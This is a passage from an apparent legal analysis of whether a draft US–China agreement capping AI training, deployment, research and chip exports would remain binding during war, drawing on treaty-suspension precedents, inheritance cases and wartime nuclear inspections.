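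Acting Attorney General Francis Biddle had advised Roosevelt that the convention assumed normal peacetime shipping and that the war had removed this basis. Lawyers call this a fundamental change of circumstances, and Zrilič cites the American suspension as an example. The President therefore did not need to argue that war suspends treaties between enemies.

Like the training cap, the convention sets a numerical limit for safety, restricts private companies as well as governments, and becomes harder to obey when a war creates demand for more capacity. Roosevelt also avoided a slow withdrawal procedure, and a government bound by the draft agreement might want to do the same. The main difference is that an overloaded ship chiefly endangers the people and cargo on board, while Scher and colleagues believe that a single breach of the AI limits could endanger everyone.

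Governments later made wartime suspension easier. The 1948 convention on safety at sea allowed any party affected by a war, whether as a belligerent or as a neutral, to suspend all or some of the convention's safety regulations. A government seeking release from the AI limits could use this to argue that countries do not expect safety rules to bind them fully in wartime. A defender of the limits could reply, as with the naval treaties, that those countries put the exception in writing.

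#### Whether a change of circumstances would suspend the AI limits

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention now sets strict conditions for this argument. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. The International Law Commission treats this argument as separate from the question of how war affects treaties, and considers examples that rely on the argument irrelevant to that question.

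Courts have rarely accepted the argument. The main exception Zrilič discusses is *Racke*, in which the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, upheld the suspension of a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia after war began there in 1991. Yugoslavia was also breaking up, so the war was probably not the only change that mattered.

An American or Chinese government could make a reasonable case on the second condition, because the draft agreement relies on verification and a war would probably force the inspectors to leave. The other conditions would be harder to meet. Negotiators who wrote a clause on military strikes against data centres could hardly claim they had not foreseen fighting between the parties. The training ban would also require the same thing in wartime as in peacetime, although obeying it might be a much greater burden for a government.

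The duty to switch off chips that nobody can monitor would cover far more chips once the inspectors had left. A judge might therefore find that war had radically transformed this duty, even if it had not transformed the training ban. No court has applied Article 62 to limits of this kind.

### New START and other exits since 2022

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation.

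*Treaties in Limbo*, an article on the Fordham International Law Journal's student blog, reports that Russia then refused inspections, stopped sending the required data and notifications, and would not convene the commission through which the two countries discussed the treaty. The United States responded by restricting its own cooperation. Both countries continued to recognise the numerical limits, but compliance became harder to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

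Russia justified suspending New START by citing wider security concerns and American policy. Its foreign ministry also cited a fundamental change of circumstances and accused the United States of failing to count some converted launchers towards the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia did not argue that its war in Ukraine had suspended the treaty by operation of law, which would have been difficult because the treaty's two parties were not at war with each other.

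Of these examples, New START is closest in design to the draft agreement, because two rival powers accepted a numerical cap and inspections. It suggests that a government may want to stop inspections without abandoning the cap. But a country usually needs years to expand its nuclear forces substantially, while it could complete a prohibited training run in months. In a war, a government might therefore be less willing to trust that its opponent was still observing an AI limit than a nuclear one.

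The Fordham article also notes that the Vienna Convention does not specify how long a suspension may last, or whether a party may suspend the obligations that make the treaty work. This gap would affect an AI agreement. The article proposes clearer limits on suspension and a minimum exchange of information while a dispute continues.

The table shows the other main exits from arms treaties since 2022.

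| Treaty | What happened | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft | Russia withdrew in November 2023 | The treaty's withdrawal clause |
| The same treaty | The United States and its NATO allies suspended it in late 2023 | In the American statement, a fundamental change of circumstances caused by Russia's withdrawal and its war in Ukraine |
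| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Lithuania withdrew in March 2025 | The treaty's withdrawal clause |
| Mine Ban Convention | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026 | The treaty's withdrawal clause |
| The same convention | Ukraine announced a suspension in July 2025 | A fundamental change of circumstances caused by Russia's invasion |

Ukraine's suspension is the most useful of these for the AI case because Ukraine was at war and trying to escape a ban on a weapon it wanted to use. The Mine Ban Convention allows withdrawal, but a country that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine announced a suspension instead, and several other parties objected. A government facing the draft agreement's 12-month notice period might look for a similar way around it. But Russia had never joined the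 convention, so Ukraine, like Britain in 1939, was suspending promises to countries it was not fighting.

None of these governments appears to have relied mainly on the rule that war itself may suspend or end a treaty. Zrilič found that, as of 2022, no state had invoked that rule over the war in Ukraine. Ukraine did not invoke it even for its 1997 friendship treaty with Russia, although *Karnuth* lists friendship treaties among those that war annuls. In 2018, more than four years after Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine instead gave notice that it would not renew the treaty, citing Russia's breach.

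Zrilič suggests that Ukraine may have wanted to avoid making the conflict worse, or may not have expected the argument to succeed. Governments often end or suspend treaties without giving legal grounds, and some give them very late. Britain took almost 200 years to state that a 1790 convention with Spain had ended when the two countries went to war in the 1790s. The lack of recent claims is therefore weak evidence that governments have rejected the rule.

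It is also unclear how far the war in Ukraine has changed attitudes to arms limits in general. *The State of Arms Control* (Baev, Gómez Triana and Marsh, 2024) concludes that the invasion seriously damaged arms control treaties, especially those affecting Europe, but that countries still largely comply with international norms and treaties.

A government seeking release from the AI limits would probably rely on both legal grounds. The effect-of-war argument has less recent practice to support it, but it would let the government raise the broader question of whether the limits were compatible with fighting a war.

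## Whether training and deployment limits are compatible with fighting a war

The compatibility test comes from two inheritance disputes, one from each world war. Cardozo set it out for New York's highest court in *Techt v. Hughes* (1920), and the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in *Clark v. Allen* (1947). In both cases, a claim to American land depended on a treaty that did not mention war, and the landowner had died after Congress declared war. The heirs therefore had only a promise and no vested right when the war began, but both courts held that the promise still bound the United States.

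These are the best precedents for a defender of the AI limits, because they show that a continuing promise to an enemy can survive war. Their weakness is that who owned a few plots of land had almost no effect on who won either war.

### Sara Techt's inheritance

James Hannigan, an American citizen, died without a will on 27 December 1917. He owned land in New York City and had two daughters. One of them, Sara Techt, had married an Austro-Hungarian citizen living in the United States, and a 1907 act of Congress had given her his nationality. The United States had declared war on Austria-Hungary twenty days before her father died. If she could not inherit, the land would go to her sister, Elizabeth Hughes.

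New York law allowed "alien friends" to inherit land. Techt had lived peacefully in the state throughout, and a lower court had accepted that she was an alien friend. Cardozo disagreed, because the term had always meant a citizen of a country at peace with the United States. Her claim therefore depended on an 1848 treaty with Austria, which applied when a citizen of one country would have inherited land in the other but for being a foreigner. The treaty gave such an heir "a term of two years to sell the same" and the right to take the money home. Earlier courts had read this as giving the heir ownership, on condition that the heir sold the land in time.

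Cardozo found that writers on international law agreed about only a few kinds of treaty. They agreed that war ends alliances but not treaties that fix borders or regulate the fighting. He thought one standard explained all these results, under which courts enforce provisions "compatible with a state of hostilities", unless a government has expressly ended them, and refuse to enforce the rest.

He presented this standard as a presumption that a country at war has not ended a treaty, although it may be free to do so. Until the President or Congress acts, the judge asks whether enforcing the provision would conflict with the "policy or safety of the nation" during the war.

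Cardozo answered that question by looking at how the government was treating enemy nationals in other ways. Those living peacefully in the United States could still buy and sell property, so he saw no reason to stop them from inheriting it. Even an heir living in Austria would do no harm, because an official custodian would hold the property and keep the proceeds of any sale in the United States. Three days before the judgment, Congress had also ordered the return of seized property to American-born women who had married German or Austro-Hungarian men before the United States entered the war. Cardozo added that keeping the promise would protect Americans who inherited land in Austria, and Techt kept her share.

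Hughes's side could cite several respected writers who thought war ends or suspends commercial treaties, and the 1848 treaty supplemented a commercial treaty. Cardozo replied that a treaty's title does not turn a promise about land into a promise about trade. By the same reasoning, a judge could not decide the AI case simply by calling the draft agreement "arms control".

### Alvina Wagner's will

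*Clark* concerned the estate of Wagner, a Californian who signed her will on 23 December 1941, twelve days after Congress declared war on Germany, and died the next year. Article IV of the 1923 treaty with Germany was nearly identical to the Austrian clause, but gave German heirs three years to sell. A federal appeals court held that wartime legislation and the 1921 peace treaty with Germany had abrogated Article IV.

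The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision as far as the land was concerned. It separated two ways in which a provision can fail:

1. The provision itself may conflict so clearly with a state of war that courts should not enforce it. The Court's example was *Karnuth*, the border-crossing case.
2. The President or Congress may have adopted a policy "quite inconsistent" with enforcing the provision, even if it could operate in wartime.

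Under the Trading with the Enemy Act and the orders made under it, Germans could not do business with Americans or take money out of the country. The Court therefore assumed that these wartime rules had abrogated the heirs' rights under Article IV to sell the land and withdraw the proceeds, even though officials could license such transactions. The right to inherit remained. This division is surprising because the clause did not expressly mention inheriting. The Court had inferred that right from the rights to sell, to withdraw the proceeds and to be free from discriminatory taxes.

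The California relatives argued that the inheritance right made no sense when the government could seize whatever the Germans inherited. The Court answered that seizure was optional, and that officials could use seized property to pay the heirs' American creditors. Congress had also expressly authorized the President to stop enemy nationals from acquiring property. He had not used this power against inheritances, and the Court took this as a sign that the treaty right remained in force.

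The victory did not extend to Wagner's personal property, because the treaty protected German heirs to it only if she had been German herself. The Court assumed for its ruling that she was American, in which case California law determined who received it.

Both judgments came after the fighting had stopped. A judge hearing the AI case might have to rule during the war, knowing much less about what harm enforcing the treaty would do.

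### Deployment, research and chip exports

No court has applied the compatibility test to a limit on AI, so the results suggested here are inferred from precedent. The cap on training is the hardest case. The other limits are easier to assess because parts of them either have little military value or plainly require dealings with the enemy.

#### The deployment ban

Article I of the draft agreement forbids parties to deploy superintelligence but lets armies use models that existed before the agreement. A judge would probably find the ban compatible with war, because armies could still use those older models and few governments would argue in court that they needed an AI capable of destroying humanity.

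A government that believed it could control a superintelligence might argue that the limits are incompatible with fighting a war. Scher and colleagues accept that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give them unrivalled military power, and they define superintelligence by what it could do, whatever its owner intends. The ban would then deprive a losing country of the one weapon that might save it. But nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence obey, and a judge who accepted that would see the weapon as a danger to the country deploying it.

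The more likely dispute is over whether a model counts as superintelligence. A defence ministry could say that its new battle-planning model is very capable but falls short of superintelligence. The draft assumes that unauthorised development aims at superintelligence, but that would not settle whether a finished model met the definition. If the ministry won, the ban would not apply to the model, and the judge would have no reason to suspend the ban.

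#### Research restrictions

The draft divides sensitive research into "Banned Research," which parties must prohibit, and "Controlled Research," which they may allow if they monitor it and let a division of the joint technical body review it.

A judge would probably refuse to enforce that review during a war, because American researchers would be handing their work to the enemy. Each party has a representative in the division, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. Such disclosure is much like the payments to Germany that wartime law prevented in *Clark*. A judge could drop the duty to disclose while keeping the prohibition on the most dangerous research.

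A government can comply with the research prohibition without any contact with the enemy, and the prohibition doesn't cover most research on specific applications, such as a robot built for one task. But it would become a greater disadvantage in a long war. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years of unrestricted research would cut it by a factor of 27, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP could do what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. A government might want that research even more than permission for larger runs, and could make a good argument that the ban on designing better AI chips was holding back its weapons.

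A defender of the limits could also cite that growth in capability. If research could make a permitted training run dangerous within a few years, lifting the research ban would defeat the purpose of the training cap even if everyone obeyed the cap.

#### Chip exports

The export rules in Article VI would probably divide as the inheritance clause did in *Clark*. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval. An American court would not make officials approve a shipment of chips to China during a war with China, even if Congress had passed no new law. Trade that strengthens an enemy was already illegal, as Cardozo noted in *Techt*.

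Sales to countries outside the agreement carry a presumption of denial. This rule seems compatible with fighting a war when obeying it only means refusing to sell, as it usually does, but it would cause difficulty if an ally had never joined. If the United States were at war with China and wanted to send such an ally 5,000 chips for air defence, the technical body would have to authorise the sale, and China could veto it, which the United States would not accept.

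A defender could reply that the ally does not need the chips shipped to it, because the draft allows outsiders to use chips in a party's data centres over the internet. The ally could run its air-defence software on American machines, though this would work less well if the enemy cut undersea cables or jammed communications. A judge who followed Cardozo's advice to limit a refusal to "the needs of the occasion" could release the United States from the ban on sales to that ally and keep the ban on other sales.

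Chip controls would protect only partly, because an enemy can use commercial AI services without owning the hardware. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that a group linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces. A government could use this to argue that the export ban was not worth keeping. The ban would still have some value, though, because more chips would let an enemy train and run models that no American company could switch off.

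### Military AI and the training cap

The case for suspending the training cap starts from how much armed forces already use AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform. After a month the total was 13,000. Away from the battlefield, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had almost 1.7 million users by July.

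Officials also want the newest models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warning that American forces would be at a disadvantage if they depended on one company's model and it "hadn't kept up with the frontier". During the war, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models in Maven with others, and Michael said users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

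A government could use this evidence to argue that the cap, unlike Techt's inheritance, would hinder the war effort. For as long as the war lasted, it would stop the armed forces from building a tool that they use to choose targets. The government could add that the naval powers between the world wars would not accept limits on shipbuilding without a wartime exit, and that few governments would knowingly accept a limit on AI without one.

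The best reply is that the cap would leave the armed forces with the kind of AI they used in Iran. The models in Maven already existed when the attack began, and the draft lets parties keep using models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many more will exist by the time any agreement enters into force.

Armed forces could also adapt those models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of text (about three-quarters of a word). The draft allows 10^22 FLOP without approval, which would be enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, or some 12 billion words. An air force could retrain an old model on its entire archive of maintenance records and intelligence reports without coming near that limit.

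Much of the benefit also seems to come from giving people better access to existing models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that specialists working beside US Transportation Command staff built dozens of prototype applications during the Iran war. A larger training run would not remove the obstacle that one official described to DefenseScoop in September. The official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to email.

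Faster targeting has not won the war either. O'Connor reports that the American commander in the region had told Washington by July that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. A larger model given the same outdated intelligence could have made the same mistake.

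The government has a good answer to much of this, because the United States fought Iran with a large lead in AI. In a war with China, both sides would have capable models, and a small lead could matter much more. American forces also switched to newer models during the Iran war and preferred them, which suggests that they would be worse off without later improvements. Judges would be reluctant to overrule a general who said that older models were inadequate.

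The evidence therefore shows clearly that AI has become important in war, but less clearly that a country needs new training runs above the cap to fight one. Under *Clark*, a provision fails on its own terms only if its conflict with fighting a war is clear enough "to make clear that it should not be enforced". A government relying only on evidence from the Iran war would probably not meet that standard. It would have a stronger case if it could identify a particular weakness, such as an inability to detect the enemy's new drones, and show that only a larger model could correct it.

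#### Limits on governments and rights of individuals

A government could also object that both precedents protected private people. Cardozo distinguished between a treaty as an agreement between states and a treaty as a source of individual rights, and his decision concerned the second. Nobody's home or inheritance depends on the training cap. Congress could confiscate the land if a judge decided Techt's case wrongly, but the harm from wrongly holding the country to a military limit might be impossible to repair.

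The objection has force, but Cardozo did not confine his standard to individual rights. He took it partly from the Institut de Droit International's 1912 rules, which excuse belligerents only as far as the necessities of war require. He also quoted James Kent, an earlier New York judge, who thought war made it even more important for countries to keep their word. Neither source makes an exception for promises that inconvenience an army.

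The difference would probably affect how much evidence a judge demanded. In *Techt*, the court had nothing to weigh against the heir's claim. In the AI case, a defence secretary would swear that the cap was causing deaths, and most judges would give that statement considerable weight.

#### If the enemy may be breaking the cap

The cap restrains both countries equally only if both obey it, and in wartime neither could be sure the other was obeying it. A country that kept to 10^24 FLOP while its enemy trained at 10^26 would have disarmed unilaterally. This is the government's most serious argument because it does not depend on showing that larger models are needed against an enemy that obeys the cap.

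A breach could also be quick. At the efficiency the drafters assume, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a data centre with 10,000 of them performs 10^19. It could complete a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half days, and one of 10^26 in nearly four months. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 chips, but it is hard to tell from satellite images which calculations the chips are performing.

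The inheritance cases give some support to a defender of the cap. Cardozo valued the 1848 treaty because it protected Americans with land in Austria, but he did not ask for proof that Austria was still honouring it. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require such proof about Germany either before upholding the right to inherit land. On this reasoning, a judge need not stop enforcing a treaty because the enemy's conduct is uncertain. If China had broken the cap, the United States could respond to the breach, but that is a separate legal ground with its own requirements.

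A difference in remedies weakens that reply. If Austria had secretly cheated American heirs, they could have claimed compensation after the war, but a country that lost a war because its enemy had secretly trained a better model would have no such remedy. The loss of assurance alone may not make the cap incompatible with hostilities, but it would make a judge more willing to accept a government's decision to suspend the cap.

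### The safety of the nation

A defender of the cap could use Cardozo's test against the government, because it refers to the "policy or safety of the nation". If large training runs might produce an AI that nobody can control, enforcing the cap protects the nation's safety even during a war. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A country that took that risk to avoid defeat would not obviously be safer.

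The government would call its own experts, who could point to the larger models developers had already trained without disaster. They could also quote the drafters, who admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous or can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

#### Whether a judge could weigh forecasts of AI risk

Judges regularly decide between competing experts, but usually about events that have happened or risks that people have measured. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if developers built AI that outperformed people at every task. A judge could learn from this that many informed people were worried, but not whether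 one particular run, at three times the cap, was too dangerous.

A judge could avoid the problem by relying on the treaty itself. By ratifying it, the President and Senate would have accepted its preamble, which treats superintelligence as a threat to everyone's life. The judge would then have to decide only whether the political branches had withdrawn that forecast, not whether it was right. This fits Cardozo's approach well, since he looked for the nation's policy in statutes and proclamations rather than in his own opinions about military strategy.

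One could reply that the President and Senate accepted the forecast in peacetime, when the cap held back only commercial progress, and that they might have weighed the danger differently if they had been facing defeat. A judge could still answer that they knew wars happen, and that Congress could suspend the cap within days by passing a law.

The standard of proof offers another answer. Under *Clark*, the incompatibility must be clear, so if honest experts disagree about whether the cap makes the country safer or weaker, the party asking for release has not met the standard. This would favour the cap without requiring the judge to believe any forecast of extinction. But it assumes that the judge treats the cap like an ordinary treaty provision. A judge who feared losing the war more than a rogue AI might reverse the burden of proof without saying so.

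*Techt* also contains a warning against arguments from remote dangers. The old English explanation for barring foreigners from inheriting land was that in wartime they might fortify themselves inside the kingdom, like the Greeks in the Trojan horse. Cardozo called this "artificial and far-fetched". The government could apply that remark to predictions of superintelligence, and the defender of the limits could apply it to the claim that one more training run would decide the war.

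The wording of *Clark* is also a problem for the defender. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Cardozo's phrase about policy or safety with approval, but when it applied the test to Wagner's land, it asked only whether the inheritance right was incompatible with "national policy". This suggests judges should look for decisions by the President and Congress and leave questions of safety to them. An argument based on AI risk would therefore be much stronger if Congress had stated the danger in the implementing statute.

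### Wartime policy on AI

A government that failed to show that the cap was inherently incompatible with war could still argue that it had adopted a contrary policy. American lawyers could cite, among many documents, the AI strategy memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, which called for speed throughout the armed forces. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports. Alignment here means making an AI system behave as its makers intend. He also sought to give the armed forces the full benefit of America's AI computing resources (Department of War, 2026), and promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that stood in the way, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

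These statements would carry little weight against a later treaty, although they sound hostile to any limit on AI. Ratifying the draft agreement would change the government's policy, and a judge would expect the department to follow the new policy. The strategy would matter only if the President or the department repeated it after the war began.

Its content also conflicts with the cap less than its tone suggests. Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The department could meet that target with models trained below the cap. The U.S. Supreme Court read the wartime property laws in a similar way in *Clark*, looking for an actual conflict with the right to inherit rather than general hostility to the enemy.

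A lawyer might also mention that President Trump had the Pentagon's AI office renamed the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the Pentagon to publish more about its work. The name alone would not prove that the United States had decided to build superintelligence.

Laws that Congress passed for the war, such as an order to train a model above the cap, would be clearer evidence. If Congress had only given the President power to waive the cap, and the President had not used it, *Clark* would help the defender, because the Court there treated the President's unused power to block inheritances as evidence that the right to inherit continued.

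### Border clashes, general wars and civilian training

The result would also depend on how serious the war was and who wanted to train the model. Cardozo told judges to consider one provision at a time in the dispute before them, so a court could reach different answers for a military laboratory and a company.

Suppose American and Chinese ships exchange fire for two weeks and then accept a ceasefire. Neither country declares war or bans trade with the other. A government would struggle to show that it needed a new model for this clash. A large data centre could finish a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a few days, but the armed forces would still have to test the model and put it into service, and the Pentagon aims to deploy models within 30 days of their release. The fighting would probably be over before anyone could use the new model.

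Courts would also have much less evidence of a contrary policy after a two-week clash. The judges in *Techt* and *Clark* could consult detailed wartime laws about enemy nationals and their property, but Congress might not have passed any such laws in so short a time. Even the presumption in favour of chip sales could then formally survive, although officials would probably be reluctant to approve a shipment during the fighting.

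The speed of a training run could also make a short clash more dangerous for the cap. If inspectors left on the first day, each side might fear that the other would finish a prohibited run before they returned. But this mutual fear is also a reason to keep the cap, because a judge who lifted it would permit both countries to race because of a dispute that might end within days.

In a general war lasting several years, the government's case would be much stronger. Both sides would have time to train models, learn from the fighting and train better ones, and Congress would probably have passed laws organising the economy for war. A judge could find that refusing the armed forces a larger model conflicted with national policy, even if the treaty had made sense in peacetime.

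A civilian run would be harder to justify. If an American company wanted to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for writing advertisements, stopping it would not weaken the armed forces and might free chips and electricity for them. Under Cardozo's approach, a judge could keep the cap for that company while allowing a military run.

Military and civilian AI are often the same product. Vincent reports that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models in both classified and unclassified systems. A company could therefore claim that any large model might help the war effort. A judge could ask for better evidence, such as a contract or an order from the Department of War that predated the training run, but the department could easily supply either if it wanted the model.

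An exception for military runs would also be hard to keep narrow. Chinese intelligence could not tell from outside whether an American data centre was training an air-defence model or a general-purpose one, and would probably assume it was general-purpose. The defender could argue that the judge should refuse the exception because it would destroy the cap. The government could use the same fact to argue for complete release from the cap.

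The table sets out the likely results if neither the President nor Congress has decided the matter.

| Limit | Two-week clash | General war lasting years |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying superintelligence | Compatible | Compatible |
| Training cap, civilian run | Compatible | Probably compatible |
| Training cap, military run | Probably compatible | Uncertain, and harder to defend as the war goes on |
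| Prohibition on dangerous research | Compatible | Probably compatible, though weaker for AI chip design |
| Disclosure of research to the joint body | Doubtful | Incompatible |
| Presumption of approval for chip sales between the enemies | Doubtful | Incompatible |
| Ban on chip sales to outsiders | Compatible | Compatible, except perhaps for supplies to allies |

The military run in a general war is the only entry on which the inheritance cases give almost no guidance, because neither Techt nor Wagner's relatives wanted anything the army needed. A judge would have to decide how far a test developed for harmless promises applies to a promise that might affect the outcome of the war, and would probably look first for some sign that the enemy was still keeping the same promise.

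## Inspection between enemies, and whether the limits stand without it

A judge deciding whether the training cap stays in force during a war would want to know whether the enemy was also complying with it. In peacetime, inspectors and sensors would provide that information. But most of the draft agreement's checks require people to cross a border or data to reach a foreign government, and a country at war has good reason to stop both.

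### How the draft agreement checks compliance

Each country must first declare its large clusters in a chip register, which must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Before a monitored training run, the country must also give the technical body's staff supervised access to the training code and data, either at the data centre or through a secure remote system. It must supply copies of the model, finished or unfinished, on request.

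Supply-chain tracking begins in the factories that make memory and processors and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. Monitors need access to each factory, and inspectors may watch chips being moved. Much of this work would happen outside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

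On-site inspection involves the most direct contact. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China visit the data centre to check that the code uses only approved techniques. They may not take away data or storage devices. Other inspectors check day-to-day chip use. The draft suggests that a team should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A challenge inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either enemy could block it.

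Remote monitoring reduces the need for visits. Operators declare what their chips have done, and the technical body can rerun some of that work to check whether the results match. Meters record power, heat and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables that make large training runs impractical. The cables would still limit training after the inspectors left, as long as nobody replaced them.

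On-chip mechanisms would report on a chip's use or let the Executive Council switch it off remotely. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around the current versions, and that secure ones may need two to five more years of development.

The research ban needs different checks, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and an official from the researcher's own country could attend. The two governments would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make these checks practical.

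### Enemy inspectors and wartime law

No court has decided whether a country must admit arms inspectors from its enemy. The closest precedent is *Karnuth*, which held that the War of 1812 ended the right to cross the Canadian border freely. The Supreme Court worried that free passage would help people communicate with the enemy. An inspector's position is weaker than that of the two workers in that case, because a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be there to report to Beijing.

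Wartime restrictions on enemy nationals support the same conclusion. In *Techt*, Cardozo described those that the United States imposed during the First World War. Germans living in the country could not go near forts, arsenals or munitions factories. Austro-Hungarians could enter the country only at places and under conditions set by the President. A modern government would see a data centre running targeting software as much like a munitions factory. If the President issued similar rules, a judge would probably find the duty to admit Chinese inspectors inconsistent with national policy.

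During a two-week naval clash there might be no such rules. A judge would then have less reason to excuse the United States from admitting inspectors, especially if the inspectors already lived near the site. Officials could still keep them out of a particular building for a few days on safety grounds, and no one would have to decide whether the treaty was suspended.

Interviews and embedded auditors would probably stop for the same reasons as inspections. The draft offers protection and asylum to anyone who reports a violation, but whistleblowing would still become dangerous, because the technical body must share everything it receives with both the United States and China. An American engineer who reported a secret military training run would be informing the enemy and could be prosecuted.

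#### Chip registers as targeting information

Inspectors can use a chip register to find where chips are held, and an air force could use it to find targets. The drafters wanted countries to concentrate their chips partly because that makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

A register would help an attacker most with small and medium sites, including any that a military had kept inconspicuous. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and the press has reported where many of them are. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips without help.

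Iran has raised a similar concern about nuclear inspections. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran then wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, about the need to keep the agency's information confidential, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

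China would still have any register it had received before the war. The updates due every 90 days could stop, and a judge would probably allow that, since an update would show an enemy which sites had survived its attacks. The draft also lets a country move chips in an emergency for safety or security reasons and notify the technical body "as soon as practicable". A government could scatter its chips when the bombing began and argue that notification was not practicable until a ceasefire. Each move would make the old register less useful for both targeting and checking the cap.

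### Neutral inspectors and installed sensors

A Swiss or Brazilian inspector would not be an enemy national, so the rules on entry would be much less of an obstacle. The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve training runs, but it does not specify the nationality of those who check daily chip use. A judge could suspend the first kind of inspection and still expect the United States to admit neutral staff for the second.

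Neutral staff would not solve the problem of data, because their reports would still go to both governments. The belligerents could agree that the technical body would send only a short answer each month, such as "no run above the cap detected". A judge could not make this agreement for them, but they could make it themselves while still fighting. The International Law Commission points out that enemies can conclude binding treaties during a war, sometimes through a neutral state, and have done so to arrange safe passage for each other's personnel.

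Sensors that are already in place don't require inspectors to enter. Recording involves no contact with the enemy until the pictures leave the building, so a judge could suspend transmission but require the operator to leave the camera running and keep the recordings. After the war, inspectors could use them to work out what had happened. The technology is routine in nuclear inspection, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A government might still object that a foreign-made camera could be transmitting secretly, and a judge would find that hard to dismiss at a military site.

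A remote switch-off device would be much harder to defend. Under the draft, the Executive Council can use it only if the United States and China agree. No general would rely on that rule if American air defences ran on chips containing the device and Chinese engineers had helped design it.

The table gives the likely results in a general war if the President and Congress have not decided the matter. These results are arguments from precedent.

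| Check | Contact with the enemy | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the chip register | The enemy government receives the data | Incompatible with war |
| Approval of training runs | Enemy officials enter the data centre | Incompatible |
| Interviews and embedded auditors | Enemy officials question researchers | Incompatible |
| Chip tracking in neutral countries | None, apart from the reports | Compatible, if the reports are limited |
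| Daily checks by neutral staff | None, apart from the reports | Uncertain |
| Cameras, meters and slow cables already installed | None, if the data stay on site | Probably compatible |
| Remote switch-off | The enemy shares control of the device | Incompatible |

### Nuclear inspections in recent wars

Two recent wars show how international inspection can continue, or stop, during fighting. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and IAEA experts have been stationed there since September 2022. Karpenko's *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (2026), written for a Russian state broadcaster, reports that four specialists from the agency's 37th team began work on 20 November 2026 under the protection of Russian soldiers and police. The agency has also helped arrange local ceasefires. The seventh, in September, let engineers clear mines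 and repair a power line, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

Access has still depended on the belligerents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Russia accused Ukraine of preventing an August visit by the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi (*Ukraine Derails IAEA Chief's Visit to Zaporozhye Nuclear Power Plant*, 2026).

Zaporizhzhia is good evidence that neutral experts can work at a sensitive site for years during a war, but weaker evidence that they could check an AI cap. The experts there monitor the plant's safety, and neither country wants a nuclear accident. They do not look for a military advantage that the side holding the plant is trying to hide. Grossi has also said that the agency's technical mandate prevents it from blaming either side for attacks on the plant, whereas AI inspectors would have to report which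 country had broken the cap.

#### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

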